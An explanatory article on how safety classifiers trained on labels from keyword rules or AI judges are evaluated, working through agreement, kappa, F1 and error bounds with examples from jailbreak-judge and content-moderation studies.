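# Do Safety Classifiers Learn More Than the Rules or AI Judges That Labelled Their Data?

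## What are rule-made and judge-made labels, and what would it mean to learn more than them?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text, such as a chatbot's replies, as harmful or harmless. AI companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests and replies. They also use them as monitors, which check an AI system's conversations, actions or internal states for misuse or misbehaviour. Developers usually build a classifier with supervised learning. They gather many example texts, attach a label to each, and train a model until its outputs match the labels.

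A detector of harmful replies should detect replies that give real help with a crime or some other harmful act. This is its target concept. Its training labels come from a label source, which may be a careful person but is often a heuristic or a judge. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as a keyword list or a score threshold. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to assign labels. The classifier trained on these labels is the student.

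The student learns the target concept only through the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier is never given the written safety policy and must infer it during training from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, the student may reproduce them, but sometimes it ends up closer to the target concept than the labels were.

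### Why people do not label everything

The most obvious reason is money. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six language models at finding content that some advertisers avoid, such as drugs or military conflict, in 1,500 social media videos. The reviewers cost $974 for the whole set, and the models cost between $25 and $459. The reviewers were more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.86 to 0.91 for the models (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms). The human score is probably a little high, because it came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the same reviews.

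Harm is also rare in ordinary traffic, so a human labeller mostly reads harmless text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare". IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* reports that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 0.15% rate, a reviewer would have to check about 670 randomly chosen users to find one such user. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that rate still meant more than a million people a week, far too many for humans to review.

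Someone has to read the harmful cases once they are found. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 commercial moderators at one company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. A single survey cannot show that the exposure caused the distress, though earlier work had found the same pattern. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes similar exposure among red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to see what it will produce, and so repeatedly elicit and document disturbing material.

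Finally, when a developer changes which replies its policy allows, it has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), using a language model to do the labelling cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

### From keyword lists to judges

The simplest way to label messages automatically is to flag any that contain a word from a list. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists keywords, regular expressions (search patterns for text) and knowledge bases as typical sources of weak labels, which are easy to produce but often wrong. Researchers had long used knowledge bases for distant supervision, in which a program labels sentences by matching them against a database of known facts.

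*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a general method. Users write "labeling functions", short programs that each label some of the data and abstain on the rest. The functions overlap and contradict one another, so a statistical model estimates each one's accuracy from where they agree and conflict, without any correct answers, and combines their labels into a probabilistic label for each example. The motives were again that expert labels cost too much and the task's specification kept changing. A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built the method into a working system. It tested the models trained on the resulting labels against hand-labelled examples held back from training, which later safety work has not always done.

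Language models then took over much of the labelling. In a procedure OpenAI described in 2023, policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same examples without access to the experts' answers, and the experts use the disagreements to clarify the guideline. GPT-4's labels can then be used to fine-tune a much smaller model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, part human-annotated and part synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled data, and their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. *DT-Guard* (2026) starts from 1.9 million raw samples and keeps about 812,000, with a language model assigning an intent, then a risk category, then a safety label.

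An AI judge uses context, which a keyword list cannot do, but it can still make the same kind of mistake as a keyword list. Two of the models that Levi and colleagues tested flagged a video titled "grass dealer" as drug content, although it was about a lawn care company.

Developers train a student classifier even when the judge can do the work, because the judge is slow and expensive to run on every message. OpenAI puts smaller, faster classifiers in front of its reasoning model to pick out the content that model should examine more closely. OpenAI has also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

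### One pipeline from start to finish

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge's labels to train detectors of harmful replies. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight language models and had the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decide whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. They dropped 56 replies that the judge did not clearly label. Of the remaining 41,944, the judge had marked 1,535 (3.66%) as harmful. They used 34,946 replies for training and validation and kept 6,998 for testing. The best of their five student models, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, reached an F1 of 0.807 on the test replies.

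A developer with less money could have replaced Gemini with a simple rule. Suppose the rule labels a reply harmful if it contains "Step 1", labels it harmless if it opens with "I can't help", and gives no label otherwise. It would correctly label a numbered guide to breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi as harmful, but it would give a numbered cake recipe the same label. The rest of the pipeline would stay the same, and the classifier could still score well when tested on the rule's own labels.

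What the 0.807 means depends on where the test labels came from, and they came from Gemini. Three different comparisons are possible:

| Comparison | What it measures | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Student with label source | How closely the classifier reproduces the judge's labels | F1 of 0.807 on 6,998 replies |
| Label source with target concept | How often the judge is right | 95.4% and 92.6% agreement with two human annotators on 1,050 replies |
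| Student with target concept | How often the classifier is right | No measurement |

Anyone who installs the classifier wants to know how often it is right. Testing it on labels from the source that labelled its training data measures only how often it agrees with that source. Adding the human audit of the judge still does not give the classifier's accuracy, because the audit does not show whether the classifier disagrees with the judge on replies the judge labelled correctly or on those it labelled incorrectly.

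The audit is also only a proxy for the target concept. One annotator marked 161 of the 1,050 replies as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of the replies, no more often than the judge agreed with either of them.

### How the scores work

The standard scores all come from a confusion table, which counts the ways in which two sets of labels can match or differ. Mishra and colleagues report the judge's and the annotators' totals along with their rates of agreement, and the four cells follow by arithmetic. This is the judge against the annotator who marked 161 replies, with the annotator's labels as the reference labels, the ones that count as correct for scoring:

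| | Annotator: harmful | Annotator: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: harmful** | 138 | 25 | 163 |
| **Judge: harmless** | 23 | 864 | 887 |
| **Total** | 161 | 889 | 1,050 |

Agreement, the share of cases on which the labels match, is (138 + 864) / 1,050, or 95.4%. Sensitivity (also called recall), the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, is 138 / 161, or 85.7%. Specificity, the share of harmless cases that it passes, is 864 / 889, or 97.2%. Precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 138 / 163, or 84.7%.

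F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.852 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 leaves out the 864 cases that both labellers passed.

Cohen's kappa deals with a weakness of plain agreement. A labeller that called every reply harmless would agree with this annotator 84.7% of the time without detecting anything. Kappa subtracts the agreement that the two labellers' label frequencies would produce by chance:

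$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. The judge calls 15.5% of the replies harmful and the annotator 15.3%, so by chance both would say "harmful" on 2.4% of cases and "harmless" on 71.5%. That makes $p_e$ about 0.739 and kappa 0.825. The labeller that passes everything gets a kappa of zero.

These numbers depend on which annotator the judge is compared with. When the same judge labels on the same replies are compared with the other annotator's, both call 94 replies harmful, only the judge flags 69, only the annotator flags 9, and both pass 878. Sensitivity rises to 91.3%, precision drops to 57.7%, and kappa is 0.667. Precision also depends on the share of replies that are harmful. The judge flagged 15.5% of the audited replies but only 3.66% of the full collection. If it kept the sensitivity and specificity in the table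 above on a collection where 3.66% of replies were harmful, its precision would fall to about 54%.

### Correction, expansion and copying

"Learning more than the heuristic" can mean two testable things. Label correction means that the student is right on cases where its label source was wrong. Coverage expansion means that it is right on cases where its label source gave no label. With the "Step 1" rule, a student that passes the cake recipe has corrected a label, and a student that flags burglary advice written as an ordinary paragraph has expanded the coverage. A student that only copies the rule has learned the two phrases, so it flags the recipe and has no basis for judging text that contains neither phrase.

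Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, separate these two effects (they call the first "pseudolabel correction") and test both with a very crude rule. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. They instead trained a simple classifier on a pretrained language model's numerical representation of each review. On negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive ones, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so there was no net gain. The student still disagreed with the rule on as many as 29% of these positive reviews, so it corrected some labels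 and spoiled others. On reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones. The fair comparison there is with guessing, because the rule gave no label to compare against. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

*Snorkel* gives a hand-picked example of coverage expansion from medicine. A sentence describes a muscle disease that appeared as weakness after a patient received magnesium. None of the 33 labeling functions labeled it, but the student correctly classified it as linking magnesium to the disease. Across four text tasks, Ratner and colleagues found that the student's recall was on average 43% higher, in relative terms, than the combined rules'. On the task of finding married couples in news articles, though, the student's F1 was lower than the rules', at 54.2 against 57.4 out of 100.

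Developers can try to make copying harder. The Qwen Team wrote pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the student would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. This helps with the cues that somebody thought to pair, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the voting models share.

A student can also correct some of its source's labels and mislabel other examples that the source got right. With only two possible labels, every disagreement is one or the other, so the student is more accurate only if its corrections outnumber its new mistakes. To compare the two, Zhu and colleagues score the label source as a classifier on the same clean test labels as the student. They report the student's relative gain, $(P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{source}}) / P_{\text{source}}$, where $P$ is accuracy or F1, and regard a training method as useful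 only if the gain is above zero.

When a judge supplies the labels, there is almost no room for coverage expansion. Gemini gave a clear label to all but 56 of the 42,000 replies that Mishra and colleagues planned to use, so their student models could learn more than Gemini only by correcting its labels. On a test set that Gemini had labelled, each correction would have counted as an error.

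## What can high agreement with the label source prove?

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes a classifier's *risk*, which is how often it differs from the truth, from its *disagreement rate*, which is how often it differs from a source of labels that may be faulty. The same distinction matters when medical researchers test a new diagnostic method against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, explains that such a study finds only "apparent" sensitivity and specificity, which are rates of agreement with the older test. The true figures can be higher or lower, within limits that simple arithmetic gives.

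### Where the disagreements fall

Suppose there are only two labels, harmful and harmless. Let $a$ be the label source's error rate, $d$ the share of cases on which the student disagrees with it, and $r$ the share of all cases on which they disagree and the source is wrong. The student can go wrong in two ways. It can repeat one of the source's mistakes, which happens on $a - r$ of the cases, or it can depart from a correct label, which happens on $d - r$. Its error rate is the sum:

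$$e = (a - r) + (d - r) = a + d - 2r.$$

The student is more accurate than its source only if more than half of their disagreements are the source's mistakes ($r > d/2$). An agreement score gives $d$ but not $r$.

Take a judge that mislabels 100 of 1,000 replies, and a student that disagrees with it on 40. The student's agreement is 96% in every row of this table:

| Disagreements where the judge is wrong | Judge's mistakes that the student repeats | New mistakes by the student | Student's error rate |
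|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 6% |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 14% |

The true error rate lies between the difference of $a$ and $d$ and their sum, so with $a$ at 10% and $d$ at 4%, it can be anywhere from 6% to 14%. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind for cases where the labeller's errors and the classifier's are related. Obradović shows that even when researchers know the exact sensitivity and specificity of the older test used as the reference, the data still fit a whole line of possible values for the new test.

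The same identity can be written in terms of shared errors. If $j$ is the share of cases that the student and the source both get wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = a - 2j.$$

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example in which two models each get two of four cases wrong and share one mistake. They agree on half of the cases and each is right on half, so agreement equals accuracy, but only because they share exactly half of their mistakes. Scoring a student on its source's labels overstates the student's accuracy if it repeats more than half of the source's mistakes, and understates it if it repeats fewer than half.

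### An exact copy outranks a perfect classifier

A perfect classifier would disagree with the judge on exactly the 100 replies the judge mislabelled, so it would score 90% on the judge's labels. An exact copy of the judge would make all 100 mistakes and score 100%, so a developer who picked the classifier with the higher score would pick the copy.

Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, warned of such reversals in email filtering, where the best filters made fewer mistakes than the people who labelled their data. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could show an error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% could show anything from 5% to 7%, so it could easily score better than the more accurate filter.

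In simulations of medical studies, however, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the measured difference in sensitivity and specificity between two tests. The effect was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. This suggests that Gemini's labels may be adequate for comparing the five student models that Mishra and colleagues trained on them, if all five picked up Gemini's mistakes to a similar degree. The labels would be a poor basis for comparing one of those students with a classifier trained on human labels.

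A developer who only wants to know whether the student is more accurate than its source can have someone carefully label just the replies on which the two disagree. In the example, those are 40 of the 1,000 replies. The student and the judge are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 960, so those replies don't affect the comparison.

Cases on which two classifiers agree can still affect which one has the higher F1. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten cases, four of them truly positive. Classifier A flags three cases that classifier B passes, and only one of the three is truly positive, so B is more accurate. Both classifiers flag three other cases and pass the remaining four. If the other three positives are among the cases both flagged, B also has the higher F1, at 0.86 against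 0.80. If they are among the cases both passed, B has an F1 of zero and A has 0.20. In about a fifth of the paper's comparisons on survey, malware and network-attack data, either classifier could still have led by 0.01 or more in F1, even with a correct label for every disagreement.

### Independent and shared errors

Agreement between two labellers depends on how accurate they are and on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 90% of a set of cases, half of them harmful. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on 100%, though neither is any more accurate.

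If a student's errors were independent of its source's, anyone who knew $a$ could work out the student's true error rate from

$$e = \frac{d - a}{1 - 2a}.$$

For the student that disagrees on 4% of cases with a judge that is wrong on 10%, this gives an impossible error rate of minus 7.5%, so their errors cannot be independent. In 1,000 cases, the judge made 100 mistakes and the student disagreed with it only 40 times, so the student must have repeated at least 60 of those mistakes. Whenever a student agrees with its source more often than the source is right, it must have copied some of the source's mistakes.

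Labellers can share errors without copying each other, because some cases mislead almost everyone. Cormack and Kołcz had two sets of labels from web users for 80,476 emails, along with much more careful labels from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition. One set of user labels disagreed with the careful labels on 5,535 emails and the other on 5,512. If these errors were independent, both sets would have been wrong on about 379 emails, but both were wrong on 1,467. AI judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict.

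Medical statisticians call this conditional dependence. Two tests are conditionally dependent if, among patients who have a disease, they tend to miss the same people, as might happen if both miss mild infections. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a constructed example in which a new typhoid test with a true sensitivity of 80% is compared with blood culture, which is assumed to miss half of all infections but never give a false alarm. Measured against blood culture, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

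Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that the distortion can go either way. He simulated a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and scored it on reference labels with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. These are the results when 10% of cases are truly positive:

| | True value | Score if errors are independent | Score if the classifier repeats every reference error |
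|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |

Independent errors in the reference labels mostly make a good classifier look worse, because some of its correct answers count as errors, but errors it shares with the reference make it look better. In an extreme case, Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases. When the classifier repeated all of the reference's errors, the two agreed on 80% of cases.

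A student is much closer to the right-hand column than an unrelated classifier would be, because it is trained to reproduce its source's labels, including the wrong ones. It is more likely to repeat those mistakes when they follow a pattern it can learn.

### Tests that help to write their own answer key

A test and its reference can share errors when the test's result helps to determine the reference diagnosis. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand x-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray is partly predicting a decision it influenced. The three studies the paper reviews tested how well police officers recognise drivers impaired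 by drugs. All three used a roadside sobriety test both as a test under study and as the reference for impairment, so their reported accuracies were open to this bias.

The problem is common even where researchers know about it. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns, and in 10 of them the comparison test was also part of the reference standard. Researchers sometimes have a reason to accept the overlap. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a trial of two bowel scans, explains that a panel of doctors may overestimate the scans' accuracy if it sees them, but may misdiagnose some patients if it doesn't.

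A safety classifier scored on its own source's labels has a similar problem, except that the source of the reference labels has shaped the classifier through its training data, rather than the classifier shaping the labels. Storey and colleagues recommend leaving a new test out of the reference standard used to evaluate it. For a safety classifier, the label source also has to be left out.

In some cases, scoring on same-source labels changes the result very little. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studied Laya, a classifier that chooses among set options for a message. A language model had generated both the training labels and the test labels. When a model from a different family labelled all 1,065 test items, it gave the same answer on 96.5% of them. On a mixed set of 224 items, Laya's accuracy was 90.2% on the original labels and 89.6% on the new ones.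 Overall, 89% of Laya's mistakes were on items where the two labelling models agreed with each other. Because Laya made many mistakes of its own, a few doubtful labels had little effect on its score. The check could not reveal mistakes that both labelling models made, and doubtful labels would have mattered more for a classifier that agreed much more often with its label source.

### When harm is rare

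Suppose 1% of 100,000 replies are harmful, and the label source has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful replies and wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 800 of its 1,790 flags are right, a precision of about 45%. The source is still right on 98.8% of all replies, but a program that labelled every reply harmless would be right on 99%.

An exact copy of the source also has 45% precision, but its precision, recall and F1 are perfect when developers score it on the source's labels. A classifier that made no mistakes would flag only the 1,000 harmful replies, and its F1 on the source's labels would be 0.57. Counting the source's flags would also put the share of harmful replies at 1.79%, when the true figure is 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct that kind of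 estimate with a set of human-labelled cases.

Two students with the same agreement score can also perform very differently in practice. Suppose each copies the source exactly, except that it leaves 500 of the source's flagged replies unflagged. For one student those 500 are all false alarms, while for the other they are all harmful replies.

| | Drops 500 false alarms | Drops 500 harmful replies |
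|---|---|---|
| Agreement with source | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| F1 on source's labels | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 30% |
| True precision | 62% | 23% |

Cohen's kappa does not distinguish the two students either, because every score against the source is calculated from a student's confusion table, and their tables are identical. Only correct labels for the 500 disputed replies would show which one is safe to use.

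Some AI judges agree with a human on most labels but still have poor precision. *Remembering More, Risking More*, a 2026 study of AI agents that store information between tasks, compared an AI judge's safety labels with a human annotator's. It reports agreement of 87% to 95% and near-perfect recall, but precision of only 0.50 to 0.69, so up to half of the judge's flags were wrong by the human's labels. A student classifier that copied this judge faithfully would raise the same false alarms.

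### High agreement and low kappa

Most of the agreement on rare harms comes from harmless cases that almost any labeller would mark as safe. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, on 1,175 replies to plainly harmful requests. The two AI labellers agreed on 98.3% of the replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65.

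The number of replies that WildGuard and the judge each flagged explains why. WildGuard flagged only two replies that the judge had not marked as fully complying with the request. The published agreement and kappa imply that both flagged the same 19 or so replies, and that the judge flagged about 18 more. WildGuard passed roughly half of the replies that the judge flagged as harmful. A program that passed everything would still have agreed with the judge on about 97% of the replies.

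Slightly lower agreement can be much stronger evidence when the cases are balanced. For *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that look things up in documents, two people checked 100 of an AI judge's labels, drawn from both of its answer categories. Each agreed with the judge on 95% or 96% of them, with kappa between 0.90 and 0.92. A labeller that always gave the same answer would have agreed with the judge only about half the time, because both categories were well represented.

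Agreement can even be lower than it would be if the judge gave the same answer every time. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, had a language model judge the safety risk of 54 replies to 18 prompts. The model agreed with Reynolds's own labels on 72.2% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.14. Always giving the most common label would have scored 79.6%. The model matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk, a failure that the agreement rate alone does not reveal. This was a small pilot, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from −0.09 to 0.33, so the result is weak evidence of how good the judge is in general.

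A labeller can also improve its agreement by never using a difficult category. In the same pilot, a larger judge labelled each reply as a success, a partial success or a failure at its task. It agreed with Reynolds on 77.8% of the replies, while giving every reply the same label would have scored 66.7%. The judge never used the "partial" label, which Reynolds had given to 11 of the replies.

High raw agreement was also easy to reach in the study by Mishra and colleagues. If harmful labels were as common in the test set as in the full collection, their best student's F1 of 0.807 means it agreed with Gemini on 98.2% to 98.8% of replies. A program that labelled every reply harmless would have agreed on 96.3%. The F1 score that the study reported better measures how well the student reproduced Gemini's rare harmful labels.

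### What agreement does establish

High agreement shows that the classifier faithfully reproduces its source's labels on cases like the test cases. That is enough for a developer who already trusts a judge and only wants a cheaper replacement for routine work.

Agreement also limits how much accuracy the developer can lose by switching from the judge to the student. Suppose careful human labelling shows that the judge is wrong on 5% of a set of replies, and the student disagrees with the judge on 2% of the same replies. The student's error rate on that set is then between 3% and 7%, whether or not the errors are independent.

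When harm is rare, a guarantee about the overall error rate is too weak, as the student that lost 500 harmful replies shows. Developers can get a stronger guarantee by counting how many of the source's flags the student keeps. In the same example, a student that keeps 95% of the source's 1,790 flags loses at most 90 of the 800 harmful replies that the source caught, so its true sensitivity is at least 71%.

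These limits hold only for data like the test data. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between WildGuard and the GPT-5.2 judge fell from 98.3% on direct requests to 62.1% on 290 replies from longer, multi-step attacks, and kappa fell to 0.28. Many of these replies gave partial help with a harmful request, which WildGuard tended to flag and the judge's strictest category left out. Counting partial help as harmful for the judge too raised agreement only to 77.9%. A student tested only on direct requests could therefore agree almost perfectly with its source and still often disagree with it on such attacks.

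The same arithmetic limits how much a student can have learned beyond its source. If it agrees with the source on 99% of the test cases, it can be at most one percentage point more accurate on them, and it reaches that limit only if the source is wrong in every disagreement. Very high agreement is therefore evidence that there was little label correction on those cases. It gives no evidence about coverage expansion, because the score excludes cases that the source left unlabelled.

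## How often are the rules and judges wrong, and on which cases?

To work out a student's possible accuracy from its agreement score, a developer has to know how often the label source is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by having people label a sample of the same cases. Published error rates range from about 5% to almost 50%.

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of replies. If the mistakes are random, they are scattered errors, which nothing in the text predicts, so a student cannot learn a pattern that would reproduce them on new text. But if they all come from the judge passing every reply that opens with an apology, they are systematic errors, which follow a feature of the text. The student can learn that feature just as it learns the target concept, and nothing in the training labels marks it as a mistake.

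Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured some of the random variation in judges' verdicts. They had 11 language models choose the safer reply in each of 2,303 pairs, then repeated the test. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the share of comparisons won by each of the models under test moved by only about half a percentage point, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Systematic errors do not cancel out, and running the judge again does not reveal them, because it repeats them.

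### Keyword rules and score thresholds

Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, have to decide whether each attempt produced a harmful reply. The simplest rule counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared a rule-based judge with human labels on 300 pairs of prompts and replies, including 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The rule agreed with the human labels on 56% of the 300 pairs.

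*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. The published error rates imply these counts:

| | Keyword rule | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged (of 62) | 33 | 3 |
| Harmful replies missed (of 38) | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with experts | 62% | 92% |

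A program that labelled every reply harmless would also have scored 62%. The keyword rule caught as many harmful replies as GPT-4 did, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. This is probably because a model can fail to help without using a standard refusal phrase, for example by rambling or changing the subject.

A keyword rule's errors are systematic almost by definition, because the same word always has the same effect. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that accept speech, lists the phrases that its rule counts as signs of refusal. The list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "avoid", "regret" and "Hello!", so the rule would count a cake recipe as a refusal if it warned the cook to avoid overmixing.

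Their results suggest that such mistakes are common. For one model without added defences, the rule counted 62% of the replies to 250 harmful requests as refusals, while an AI judge counted 51.6% as successful attacks. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 34 replies were counted as both, and the rule or the judge was wrong about each of them.

Score thresholds can also produce many false labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran jailbreak attacks on four open-weight models and used a judge called StrongREJECT to score each reply from 0 to 1. They labelled replies scoring above 0.5 as harmful, but when people checked 6,642 of these, they rated only 1,437, about 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and distribution of ratings both show that most were harmless.) The 22% does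 not carry over to ordinary conversations, because some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts at a single request, which gave the judge many chances to wrongly label a reply harmful.

### Why the same judge can score 90% on one test and 50% on another

AI judges usually do much better than keyword rules in validation tests. GPT-4 in the test above and Gemini in Mishra and colleagues' audit each agreed with people on more than 90% of replies. But four specialised safety judges averaged only 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures) on the attack replies collected by Schwinn and colleagues. Their main comparisons used a set in which half the replies were harmful, so guessing would score 50% on it.

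One of those four judges was a classifier built for HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested it on 596 replies from HarmBench's own validation set and found that it matched the majority vote of three annotators on 90.1% of them. But Schwinn and colleagues found that it was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests, and on up to 58% of a larger Gemma model's replies.

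Schwinn and colleagues attribute the gap to distribution shift, meaning that the cases a judge labels in use differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. An attack can produce distorted text that looks unlike an ordinary harmful reply. Each model also has its own style, which can mislead a judge validated on other models. Some topics are also harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. When the researchers kept only the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy.

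The scores are also lower because the set contains only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. If half of those replies are harmless, StrongREJECT is right half the time, and any judge that makes similar mistakes will also score close to 50%. The filter also removed the plain refusals that most judges get right. The near-chance accuracy therefore shows that these judges are poor at separating real harm from false alarms among replies that another judge has flagged. It does not estimate how often they are wrong on everything an attack produces.

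Changing the judges' thresholds would not have fixed this. Schwinn and colleagues measured how often a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, and chance would be 50%. The judges also shared many errors. One judge's accuracy was as low as 17% on replies that the other three all got wrong, far below its accuracy on the whole set. If the judges' errors had been independent, the two accuracies would have been about the same.

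The filter applied to every model and attack, so it is a poor explanation for the differences between them. Chance may explain some of the differences, because a few combinations of model and attack had little more than 100 labelled replies. With so few replies, an accuracy score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Even so, a developer who uses one of these judges to label replies to attacks cannot assume that its 90% validation score still holds.

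### Judges that flag too much and judges that miss harm

Lin and colleagues had annotators check their AI judge on 500 replies from five speech models. The annotators did not know which model had produced a reply, whether that model had a defence, or how the judge had labelled the reply.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **Human: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

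The judge agreed with the annotators on 90.8% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.81. Of its 46 errors, 43 were safe replies that it flagged as unsafe. It caught 98% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 14% of the safe ones, so it labelled 45% of all replies unsafe, compared with 37% for the annotators.

In all 43 false alarms, the reply opened with a clear refusal and then gave harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm, or what legitimate alternatives existed. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge was reacting to the topic, and call the result a "systematic conservative bias".

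A student trained on these labels could learn to flag careful refusals, which a safety team wants users to see. How strongly it would learn this depends on how many similar refusals the judge correctly passed, a number Lin and colleagues do not report. The effect would be stronger if the judge flagged most refusals of this kind, because the wrong labels would then outnumber the correct ones.

Gao found that the HarmBench classifier also flagged too much, while ordinary chat models prompted to act as judges mostly erred in the other direction. These counts follow from the published precision and recall:

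| Judge | Harmful replies caught (of 270) | Harmless replies flagged (of 326) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 175 | 41 | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 47 | 3 | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 16 | 2 | 57.1% |

The smallest Qwen model would have labelled 254 of the 270 harmful replies "harmless". Its precision was still 89%, so a developer who checked only the replies it flagged as harmful would have thought it was a good judge.

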